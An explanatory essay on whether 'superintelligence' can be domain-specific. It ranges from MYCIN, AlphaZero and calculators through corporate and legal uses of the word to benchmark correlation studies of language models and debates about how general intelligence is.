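MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred if-then rules. For example, if a patient had bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that ran up to 1) that they were of a type called *Bacteroides*.

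In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford published a comparison of MYCIN with physicians. They collected prescriptions for each of ten patients with meningitis from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and several less experienced people, including a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them, which made 80 verdicts on each prescriber. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists.

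The test was good evidence that MYCIN was about as competent as specialists at this task. But its lead of two verdicts out of 80 is far too small to show that it was better than the best specialist, and ten cases of one disease are little evidence of how it would perform in the rest of medicine. The result is also sobering for the specialists, since their colleagues rejected more than a third of even the best one's prescriptions.

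On the model-building definition, MYCIN showed very little intelligence. It did a limited kind of updating, revising its conclusions about a patient as laboratory results came in, but it never revised its rules. If a strain of bacteria had become resistant and a thousand patients in a row had failed to recover, MYCIN would have gone on recommending the same drug until somebody edited the program. The knowledge in its rules came from physicians, who had learned from their patients which drugs work, and programmers had written it down.

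A chess engine such as Stockfish plays far better than MYCIN prescribed, but it too doesn't learn from experience. It judges positions partly with a small neural network, whose values are fixed when its developers release a new version. If an opponent finds a weakness in that version, the weakness remains however many games the engine plays. The engine is superb at working out the consequences of a model it already has, which it does by examining millions of positions a second. In that respect it resembles the hunter-gatherer who knocked fruit down with a branch, and anyone who counts his trick as intelligent should probably consider the engine somewhat intelligent too.

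The process that improves Stockfish does learn about chess. Volunteers propose changes to the program, other volunteers' computers play thousands of test games between the old and new versions, and the developers keep the changes that make it win more often. This process, which includes people, uses evidence from the games to produce a better chess player.

AlphaZero is the hardest case, because there the learner was mostly a machine. It starts with the rules of a game and a neural network whose values are random, then improves the network in a loop:

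1. The program plays against itself. At each turn, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead and pick a move.
2. After the games, training adjusts the network so that its estimates of who was winning come closer to the actual results, and its suggested moves come closer to the ones that the search preferred.
3. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the next games contain better lessons.

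David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published the training figures in 2018. The chess version trained for nine hours and played 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. After about four hours it was stronger than the version of Stockfish they used for comparison. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. By the rating formula, that score puts it about 50 points above Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human.

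AlphaZero learned chess far faster than people, who usually need a decade or more to become grandmasters, but it used data very inefficiently. A person who played ten games a day would take about 12,000 years to play the 44 million games AlphaZero played in training. Even a grandmaster who had played or studied 100,000 games would have used less than a four-hundredth as many. A strict comparison would count only the games AlphaZero played before it reached grandmaster strength, which happened well before the end of training, but that was probably still millions of games.

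Evidence about the games was also unusually easy to produce. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, so it could generate as much evidence as its processors allowed without observing anything in the world. In Chollet's terms, the rules were a very valuable prior. Nobody can give a program exact rules for meningitis, and no hospital sees patients nearly as fast as AlphaZero played its 44 million games.

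The name "AlphaZero" refers to both the training procedure and the programs it produced. The procedure also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in 12 hours and Go in 13 days, but it trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play Go, so it belongs at G.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The procedure is a better candidate for G.2, for which they give board games as an example. Erler and Müller call Deep Blue even narrower than AlphaZero, which is true if "AlphaZero" means the procedure but not if it means the chess network.

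Genewein and colleagues insist on a similar distinction for AIXI, a theoretical agent that would earn the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Because AIXI is a way of learning, they think it should be compared with a neural network's design and training algorithm together, not with the trained network. Before AIXI is compared with a trained network, it should learn from the same data. The same rule makes sense for comparisons with people, so a trained chess network should be compared with a grandmaster, and its training procedure with a beginner who has just learned how the pieces move.

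People rarely need to distinguish playing from learning when they describe one another, because the same person does both. A grandmaster who loses a game can work out why and play differently the next day. In AlphaZero, a training process does the learning and produces a network that plays. That process took nine hours for chess, and the finished network does not learn from the games it plays afterwards.

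It makes more sense to credit a model to whatever built it from the evidence than to the people who designed the learning procedure. AlphaZero's builders deserve some credit, because they knew how to make a machine learn a board game, and that knowledge rested on decades of research. But unlike MYCIN's builders, who had to find out which antibiotic to prescribe, they did not need to know which chess moves were good, and they could never have written a program that strong by explaining their own play. Crediting them with everything AlphaZero learned would be like crediting evolution with everything a grandmaster learned.

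On the model-building definition, AlphaZero's training procedure is the best candidate here for a domain-specific superintelligence, but only if we judge it by how quickly it learns, because it learns far less efficiently from data than an ordinary club player does.

### Would a calculator count?

Bostrom lists calculators, chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, among the machines and animals that are already superhuman in narrow domains. If a system can be superintelligent in one domain, a pocket calculator seems to qualify, because it is far faster and more reliable at arithmetic than any person. But few people would call a calculator superintelligent at anything, which suggests a flaw in this reasoning.

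Morris and colleagues class calculators as "Narrow Non-AI", at level 0. This is in tension with their first principle, which is to judge systems by what they can do and not by how they do it. Calculator software outperforms 100% of humans at arithmetic, so by that principle it belongs at the top level with Stockfish. They exclude it because they judge that it isn't AI, and it is hard to see what that judgement is based on except how the software works.

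The model-building definition gives a better reason to exclude the calculator. A calculator has no evidence to weigh and predicts nothing about the world. It follows a procedure that engineers built into it. But the trained AlphaFold doesn't learn from its work either, so the distinction depends on how each system was made. AlphaFold's parameters came from a process that learned from known protein structures, while the calculator's circuits came from people who already understood addition.

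Suppose two chess programs choose the same move in every position, but one came from training and the other was written by a programmer with superhuman patience. If we judge programs by how they were made, only the first has anything to do with intelligence. This is tolerable if we are asking where intelligence went into making them, but it would be a strange way to decide which is more useful or more dangerous, since they behave identically.

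Arithmetic did not seem easy when people did it for a living, though someone might also object that it is too easy to count as a domain for superintelligence. Chess lost much of its prestige as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." If a domain stops counting when a machine masters it, no machine can be superintelligent in any domain for long.

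It seems better to accept that the calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but deny that much follows from this. The example is a very strong objection to calling any system that excels at one thing a superintelligence without qualification, but it barely counts against calling it a "domain-specific" superintelligence. "Arithmetic superintelligence" sounds silly mainly because it makes an ordinary fact sound momentous.

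Chilson and Schwitzgebel complicate the question by pointing out that people are also rather narrow. We can't detect electrical fields in water, communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. By a dolphin's standards, we might be specialists. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" settles this by implicitly referring to what interests humans, which is reasonable for a word that compares machines with people. But a system can then be "general" because its abilities fit human concerns, even if there is much it can't do.

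### How companies use the word

Companies have begun to attach adjectives to "superintelligence". In June 2025 Microsoft announced progress on a "path to medical superintelligence", based on a study by Harsha Nori and colleagues. They took 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles and turned each into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system began with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price. One language model had the full case report and released findings only on request, and another judged whether the final diagnosis matched the published one.

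Microsoft's system had a general-purpose language model play a panel of doctors with different duties, such as listing possible diseases, challenging the leading theory and keeping costs down. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Twenty-one practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. The 80% configuration also spent about 20% less on tests than the physicians did.

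This is a large margin, but the reference group was weak. The physicians were generalists, and they worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. In practice, a generalist with a baffling patient would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The MYCIN study was small, but it compared the program with specialists in the relevant field. The cases were also unlike those in a normal clinic. Journals publish puzzles because the answers are unusual, and none of the patients was healthy or had an ordinary cold. A system that always favoured rare diagnoses would do well in this test but would order many unnecessary scans in a normal clinic.

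The system was also broader than MYCIN, because the model inside it could write poems and computer programs. The word "medical" describes the job that Microsoft gave the system and tested it on, so a buyer can't infer from the word that a product lacks other abilities.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, later described medical superintelligence as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, together with highly capable planning and prediction in clinics. This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's for an engineering superintelligence, which has to vastly outperform the experts. But a system that met Suleyman's description would still have broader expertise than any one doctor, since no doctor is an expert in every branch of diagnosis.

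Harmonic, a start-up that trains AI to write proofs that a computer can check, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence", which it describes as AI with mathematical abilities superior to those of humans. This description covers one field and doesn't specify how far the AI must surpass humans, so it is closer to "superhuman at mathematics" than to any of Bostrom's definitions.

In Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence", the adjective limits whom the system serves but not its abilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, introduced the phrase in July 2025 and described an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals. Speaking to investors the same month, he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is even broader than Bostrom's definition because Bostrom permits a few exceptions.

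These adjectives could mean either that "superintelligence" alone still refers to a general system or that the word has widened. Microsoft would have had less reason to add "medical" if the bare word could already refer to a program that was good only at medicine. But people also add adjectives when a word widens. They started saying "acoustic guitar" when electric guitars became common, and an acoustic guitar is still a guitar. Medical and mathematical superintelligences might likewise one day be two kinds of superintelligence.

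Whether "superintelligence" implies general competence depends on whether people use the word alone for systems that do only one thing. IBM doesn't, and neither do the philosophers and AI researchers above. The complaint on LessWrong about people applying the word to uneven programming systems suggests some drift in usage, but those systems are language models with fairly broad abilities. For now, "local celebrity" seems the better comparison. Company names are weak evidence because a firm that sells diagnostic software has an obvious motive to choose an impressive word.

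### Campaigns and laws

People who want to restrict superintelligence have reason to define it precisely, and they mostly define it as broad competence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The introduction defines the term by describing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", though the sentence calling for the prohibition contains no definition. The introduction also contrasts such systems with AI tools, which it describes as potentially very beneficial.

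Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of a campaign essay, makes the same distinction in a table of terms. It lists chess programs and AlphaFold as "Narrow AI", which excels in its domain but lacks general intelligence, and reserves "superintelligence" for capability beyond human-level and expert-level general-purpose AI.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the United States Senate in September 2025, uses a less demanding definition. The bill defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that meets, or could easily be modified to meet, three conditions: it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human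 control.

The second condition requires breadth, so a chess engine fails it. But "match or exceed" requires no margin over human performance, and "most" is weaker than "virtually all". A system exactly as good as people at 60% of tasks would satisfy the condition, although nobody would call it superintelligent in conversation. Legislators may have had good reasons to set a low threshold, but a company could truthfully say its product was nowhere near superintelligence in the ordinary sense even if the product met the legal definition.

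The choice between a broad and a narrow meaning would matter most in a law that used the word without defining it. Suppose a parliament copied the demand from the October statement without its introduction and prohibited the development of superintelligence. A court could adopt Bostrom's meaning, or it could decide that the ban covered any system far beyond the best humans in even one domain.

| System under development | If the law covers only general systems | If one domain is enough |
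|---|---|---|
| A new version of Stockfish | Legal | Illegal |
| A better successor to AlphaFold | Legal | Illegal |
| A program far better than anyone at designing AI systems, and poor at everything else | Legal | Illegal |
| A system far better than everyone at virtually everything | Illegal | Illegal |
| A system that equals the best human in every domain but surpasses none | Legal | Legal |

The narrow reading would be absurd as policy because it would outlaw chess programs, work on protein structures that hardly anyone objects to, and, if applied literally enough, pocket calculators. A court would probably choose the broad reading for this reason.

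But the broad reading permits the program that designs AI systems, which is the one that would have worried Good. If such a program is possible, its owners could use it to build the general system that the law forbids. Building that system would be illegal, but by then designing it might take only hours. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would do better to set a limit for each dangerous ability, such as designing AI systems, breaking into computers or creating pathogens, which it could do without using the word "superintelligence".

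The last row also raises a difficulty for the broad reading. A system that matched the best human in every domain would be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived, and a firm could run a million copies of it. Neither version of the law would cover it, because both apply only to systems far beyond the best humans in at least one domain.

A ban on development has another difficulty, because developers have to know whether it applies before the system is finished. A developer who sets out to build a system that excels at chemistry alone complies with a ban on general superintelligence only if the finished system does not also excel at strategy, persuasion and everything else. A definition cannot guarantee this, because it depends on what else the system learns while learning chemistry.

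## Does excellence in one field bring competence in others?

Psychologists have studied how human abilities go together for over a century, so people are a natural place to start for anyone wondering what else a superb chemistry system might be able to do. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be quick at spotting patterns in shapes. Researchers have since found this in many populations and with many sets of tests. They call it the *positive manifold*, because the correlation between almost any two tests is positive. (Correlations run from −1, where one score falls exactly as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where they rise exactly together.)

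Spearman thought that one underlying quantity explained the pattern, and he called it *g*, for general intelligence. (It is unrelated to the *g* in the learning equation.) A common way to estimate it is to find the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, this component captures

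share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten tests were unrelated, the first principal component would explain 10% of the variance in their scores. If they all correlated at 0.4, it would explain 46%. For real human tests, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

This pattern is strong, but it doesn't make people who excel at one thing excel at everything. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.4. People who are three standard deviations above average in the first, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, are on average 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, standard deviations above average in the second. That is better than about 88% of the population, but far from superhuman.

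The pattern also doesn't show that a single ability causes it. David Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, a well-established statistical summary of the scores, from *psychological g*, a disputed capacity in the mind that would cause them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate simply because they draw on some of the same abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share 36 abilities on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. In a set of ten such tests, the first component would account for 64% of the variance, more than it usually does in real human tests, even though the example includes no general ability.

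The dispute between Spearman and Thomson matters less than one might expect for someone building a chemistry system, because skill would spread to other fields under either theory. In Thomson's, training that improved all 60 abilities behind one test would also improve 36 of the 60 behind another, without any single ability common to every field.

### Giving the tests to language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating language models as the people and *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023) did this with 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used scores from a commercial leaderboard, and Krakauer collected published scores.

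| | Models with complete scores | Tests | Variance captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. The first two are for a common factor, which excludes whatever is specific to each test, and the last two are for a principal component, which tends to give a higher percentage. Zhu also counts a model more than once if the leaderboard lists it under several settings. But every figure is above the usual human range.

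Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step use of software, while the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Once he allowed for models' release dates, the four didn't form a separate group, though he had expected they might. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found something similar with 15 benchmarks. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 when both were in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they were in different categories. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 131 of which correlate positively with one overall dimension.

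Other sets of tests give different results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variance and that three are needed for a good fit. One benchmark correlates negatively with others because it penalizes models for refusing too readily, while the others reward refusal. Such tests partly measure what a model will do, not only what it can do, so they are weak evidence about abilities. But they do show that language models have no general tendency to score well regardless of the test.

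Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. In his data, one component explained 92% of the variance on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. He concedes that the second figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a change. Zhu's leaderboard, recorded in July 2026, includes many models trained this way, and one component still explains 79% of the variance.

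Krakauer also finds that most correlations between tests turn negative once he subtracts the general component, and interprets this as specialization beneath the surface. But the subtraction itself produces some of the negative correlation. His five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, the others must be lower on average. This forces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if only noise remains, and he reports −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and programming, so there probably are some smaller groups of related skills.

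### Why do the scores rise together?

In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because both foot size and reading ability increase with age. The correlation doesn't show that bigger feet help children read. For language models, release date is similar to age, since newer models have usually had more data, more computation and better methods. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in his main factor. But when Krakauer removed the time trend from his scores, one component still captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The link between feet and reading would mostly disappear among children of the same age, so release date can't be the whole explanation for the models.

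Controlling for release date does not control for spending. Suppose three companies release models on the same day, and the first spent one million dollars on each of ten subjects, the second two million and the third three million. Suppose also that a model's score in each subject depends only on what its developer spent on that subject. Scores in different subjects will correlate perfectly across the three models. Yet if a company moved its whole law budget into chemistry, its model would be better at chemistry and hopeless at law.

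Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world, in which abilities are independent and developers pay to develop each one because their customers want them all. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can't improve a model at one thing without improving it at everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

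A correlation across models also depends on which models are in the sample. If three general models score 40, 60 and 80 on a chemistry test, and each gets the same score on a strategy test, the correlation between the tests is 1. Adding a specialist that scores 95 on chemistry and 0 on strategy changes it to about −0.3. None of the samples include AlphaFold or Stockfish, which could not attempt most of these benchmarks. The high correlations describe systems that companies built to be good at many things, so they do not show that a system good at one thing must be good at others.

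The second component in Epoch AI's data is a small clue about whether excellence in one field brings competence in others. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at working with software on their own from models that were good at vision and very advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models at its top end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic is known for concentrating on programming, but that focus had not made the models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests limits to how far their programming skill carried over.

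Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed benchmark answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers slightly better than the alternatives they tried. They also found that as models get larger, their performance can improve on one benchmark and worsen on another. Many models on that leaderboard are modified copies of one another, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Still, the result is hard to explain if developers can only raise a single general ability.

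Experiments would provide better evidence than correlations. A researcher could take two copies of a model, train one of them heavily on chemistry, and then test both on strategy, law and poetry. If the chemistry-trained copy scored higher on all three, that would favour the deep world. It is hard to find subjects that are new to the model, though, because outsiders rarely know what its developer included in the earlier training.

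### Squirrels, savants and strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so ranking minds is a mistake and "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

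Kelly is probably right that no single scale of intelligence exists, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that. A system far better than people at every kind of thinking would be ahead no matter how we weighted each kind. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing it with people one domain at a time, so his definition doesn't require a total score.

Kelly's case therefore depends on the further claim that no system could be ahead in every kind of thinking at once. He says that engineers always face trade-offs, and a mind designed to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

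Trade-offs of this kind apply when resources are fixed. A bakery with one oven has to choose between bread and pies, but a bakery with ten ovens can make more of both than the smaller one can make of either. Likewise, a large language model can beat a small one at both law and chemistry, even if its developer had to divide its training between the two subjects. The benchmark correlations fit this pattern. People can't add brain capacity, so a system with enough resources might outperform them in every field despite its own trade-offs.

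Susan Schneider's "savant" systems, which mix superhuman and subhuman abilities, are a less extreme alternative to the single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that she includes chatbots such as ChatGPT among them because they struggle with some basic tasks, such as counting. Schneider concludes that people should not wait for a machine that behaves just like a normal human before they prepare for superintelligence. A system could skip that stage, since its developers would have to make it worse at its best subjects to give it a human pattern of abilities.

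Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call such patterns "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as we do. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. For example, an image classifier that recognizes thousands of kinds of object might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one such mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people can't see. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't prove that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with that score in a person.

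Their point about IQ tests is sound, but they weaken it by saying, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans too. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and this pattern, called the positive manifold, is one of the best-established findings in psychology. We can infer something about a person's other abilities from an IQ test because psychologists have measured those correlations in people, and someone has to measure them again for each new kind of system. The measured correlations are high for language models, so in that respect these systems are less strange than they might have been. But the measurements cover only tasks that someone thought worth making into a benchmark, and a strange intelligence could have its worst gaps in tasks that seem too easy to test.

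Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to their book, they reply that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet people, unlike chimpanzees, have gone to the Moon. The two species clearly differ in kind, even though no one can say how many points ahead people are. Superintelligent machines could likewise have limits and odd weaknesses and still far surpass people.

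This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting a single scale rules out superintelligence. It doesn't show that such a gap between machines and people will develop, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for on other grounds. The comparison with chimpanzees also bears on whether abilities spread from one field to others. Humans can do orbital mechanics, although our ancestors evolved to find food, raise children and get along with one another and were never selected for that ability.

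### Proteins and laundry

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed publicly about how general human intelligence is. LeCun had said it isn't general, and Hassabis called this plainly incorrect. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three co-authors argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognizing objects. They say that humans are bad at chess and that Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since a modern computer can beat him easily.

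Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well in every computable environment, as in the Legg-Hutter score, and nobody claims that people have it. Hassabis considers brains extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so we can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems.

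People can manage only a tiny fraction of possible rules, but this matters little, mainly because most possible rules have no pattern to learn. Suppose a doctor checks whether a patient has each of 20 symptoms and then decides whether to operate. There are 1,048,576 combinations of symptoms, so the number of possible rules for deciding is 2^1,048,576, which has more than 315,000 digits. Almost all of these rules are so irregular that the shortest way to state one is to list about a million answers. No doctor could learn such a rule, and no machine could without storing the whole list, but real diseases are not that irregular.

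A more useful standard is the range of problems that actually arise and have some pattern. People do rather well by that standard, as Hassabis says, because the same kind of brain can learn plumbing, tax law or Portuguese. But LeCun's side is right that this range also includes useful problems we can't solve, such as working out a protein's shape from its sequence by thought alone.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence as a goal and aim instead for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, so an examiner doesn't have to test it on an endless list of tasks. Like other definitions based on efficient learning, theirs leaves unclear whether the system must learn in little time or from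 little data. They also leave open what makes a task "useful".

They expect the best systems to be specialists. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. One reason they give is *negative transfer*, where two tasks compete for the same adjustable values inside a network, so training on one makes it worse at the other. The other reason is that a developer's resources are finite, so working on laundry leaves less for proteins.

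The second reason depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that mastering any scientific field takes 100 units of training, with 60 spent on what every field needs, such as reading, mathematics and basic physics, and 40 on the field itself.

| | One field | Ten fields |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 100 | 1,000 |
| One general learner | 100 | 460 |

The general learner learns the common part only once, so its total for ten fields is 60 + 10 × 40 = 460, less than half the 1,000 needed for ten separate systems. Someone who wants only a chemist needs just 100 and has no reason to train the system on other fields. If the fields shared nothing, both rows would be identical, and if there were negative transfer, the general learner's total would be higher. Proteins and laundry may share very little, but much of the slogan's persuasiveness comes from that choice of example.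 The same claim about chemistry and biology would sound much less obvious.

AlphaFold, which was designed and trained as a specialist, did far better than earlier methods. But Epoch AI recalls that when language models first became powerful, programs that had learned only to predict the next word overtook specialized ones on many language tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks have a common structure. They also allow that a general system might match a protein specialist if it had specialized parts and sent each problem to the right one. Such a system would still be broad if it could do everything its parts can do, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on how a system is organized.

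SAI itself would also be broader than most definitions of artificial general intelligence require, because it could learn to exceed people at *any* human task, even if each trained copy then did only one job. The disagreement is partly about whether "general" describes the system that learns or the trained copies it produces, much as "AlphaZero" can refer to the training procedure or to the chess network.

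### What does "no free lunch" prove?

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result, David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorem* (1997). It states that every method of searching for a good solution does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning a year earlier.

A bus that is either late or on time on each of four mornings can illustrate the version for learning. There are 16 possible records. A forecaster sees the first three mornings and predicts the fourth. One forecaster expects the bus to do whatever it did most often on the first three, and another expects the opposite. Each sequence of three mornings begins two records, one in which the bus is late on the fourth morning and one in which it is on time. Each forecaster is right about one of the two, so each is right in exactly eight of the 16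 records. The same is true of any other rule for predicting the fourth morning from the first three, even an arbitrary one such as always saying "late".

This result depends on counting all 16 records equally, which amounts to assuming that the past tells us nothing about the future. Real buses are more regular. Suppose some buses are late on 90% of mornings and the rest on 10%, and neither forecaster knows which kind this one is. The first forecaster will now be right about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. The theorem is still true, but its average includes a vast number of worlds in which experience is useless or misleading, and we have good reason to think we don't live in one of them.

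The theorem proves that no learner can succeed without some assumption about the world. This counts against any claim that one method is best for every conceivable problem, and it gives Goldfeder and colleagues a fair objection to definitions that demand *literally* universal ability. But the theorem does not require the assumption to be narrow. The assumption that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones can help with buses, proteins and exchange rates, and Solomonoff's predictor relies on little else.

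The theorem also doesn't show whether a system that folds proteins would do better if it didn't fold laundry, because it compares averages over all possible problems, not performance on two particular ones. The answer depends on what the two tasks have in common and whether the network has room for both. An engineer could find out by training the network on both tasks and on protein folding alone. Goldfeder and colleagues add that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves none for any of them. This separate argument about limited energy assumes that the tasks share nothing.

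### One general learner or many services?

Even if fields share structure, developers have to decide whether to exploit it. One way to describe the choice is between a *task-based* approach, in which developers optimize a system for each task they want it to do, and a *generalization-based* approach, in which a system learns on some tasks and then handles different ones with little or no extra training. AlphaZero's chess network is a clear product of the first approach. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was an early example of the second. It had learned only to predict text, but it set records on several language tests without any training for them.

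People mostly work by generalization. Evolution and childhood train us on tasks very unlike adult jobs, and we reuse what we learned. The difference between generalizing and training on the task itself is one of degree, because it depends on where one task ends and another begins. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then beat opponents that played in other styles. Someone could describe that as one task or as successful generalization to a second.

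The task-based approach should work well wherever developers can collect plenty of data, perhaps including much of medicine, law and mathematics. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that a large collection of AI services could eventually do whatever a general superintelligence could do, although no single service would be general. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking another service's work. Some would develop new services for tasks that none of the existing ones could do.

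In the world Drexler describes, excellence in one field need not bring competence in others, because people can buy the others separately. This is close to the contingent world, with the addition of a system for producing new abilities. Developers already do some of this, and Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in collecting specialized training material for particular industries. If that works, models will keep improving at a wide range of tasks, but only as long as someone pays for each improvement.

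It is harder to say whether Drexler's collection of services would itself be a superintelligence. It could be better than people at virtually everything, unlike the companies that Bostrom excluded, but it would be a loose market and, like those companies, not a single intellect. The answer depends on whether a superintelligence needs some unity or only the ability to outperform people.

The collection's main difficulty is work that no single service covers. To ask a legal service whether a contract is safe, someone first has to notice that it might be unsafe. Noticing such problems takes at least a little knowledge of many fields, so the service that assigns the work may have to be fairly general even if the others aren't.

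### Chess and the bakery

Suppose a chain of bakeries has to forecast sales at a proposed new shop, and sales vary from shop to shop for four independent reasons: the quality of the bread accounts for 10% of the variance, the number of people who walk past for 40%, competitors' behaviour for 30% and chance for 20%. A system that models bread perfectly but models nothing else can explain only 10% of the variance. A system with mediocre models of bread, pedestrians and competitors, each explaining half the variance due to its factor, can explain 40%.

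The second system is the better forecaster because its field includes parts of other fields. To improve much further, it would have to learn about bus routes, planning law, rents and what the bakery across the road intends to do. Excellence at running a bakery therefore requires competence in other fields.

In chess, by contrast, the position on the board and a few facts about earlier moves fully determine which moves are legal and who has won. Knowing the price of wheat would not help an engine play better, so no amount of chess training will teach it that price. Nor can a system practise opening bakeries millions of times, as AlphaZero practised chess, because it takes a year or two to find out whether each real bakery was a good idea. There are also far too few chief executives for a system to learn the whole job from their records by the methods that worked for games. A machine that became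 superb at the job would probably have to get most of its knowledge by generalizing from what it learned elsewhere.

Even then, it would not have to master everything it knew about. A chief executive needs to know enough law to recognize when to hire a lawyer. Similarly, an AI that ran companies brilliantly could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape without being able to predict it unaided, and it might write bad poetry. Its knowledge would be broad but shallow in places, which falls short of Bostrom's requirement.

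A system can also do well for a while without the broad models that its field seems to require. The network that predicted orbits accurately had not learned the law of gravity, because its training didn't require it. A sales forecaster fitted to ten uneventful years could look just as accurate without any model of planning law, until the council closed the high street to traffic. Fields like business push a system towards broader models only if its training or later use includes enough changes to expose what its models leave out.

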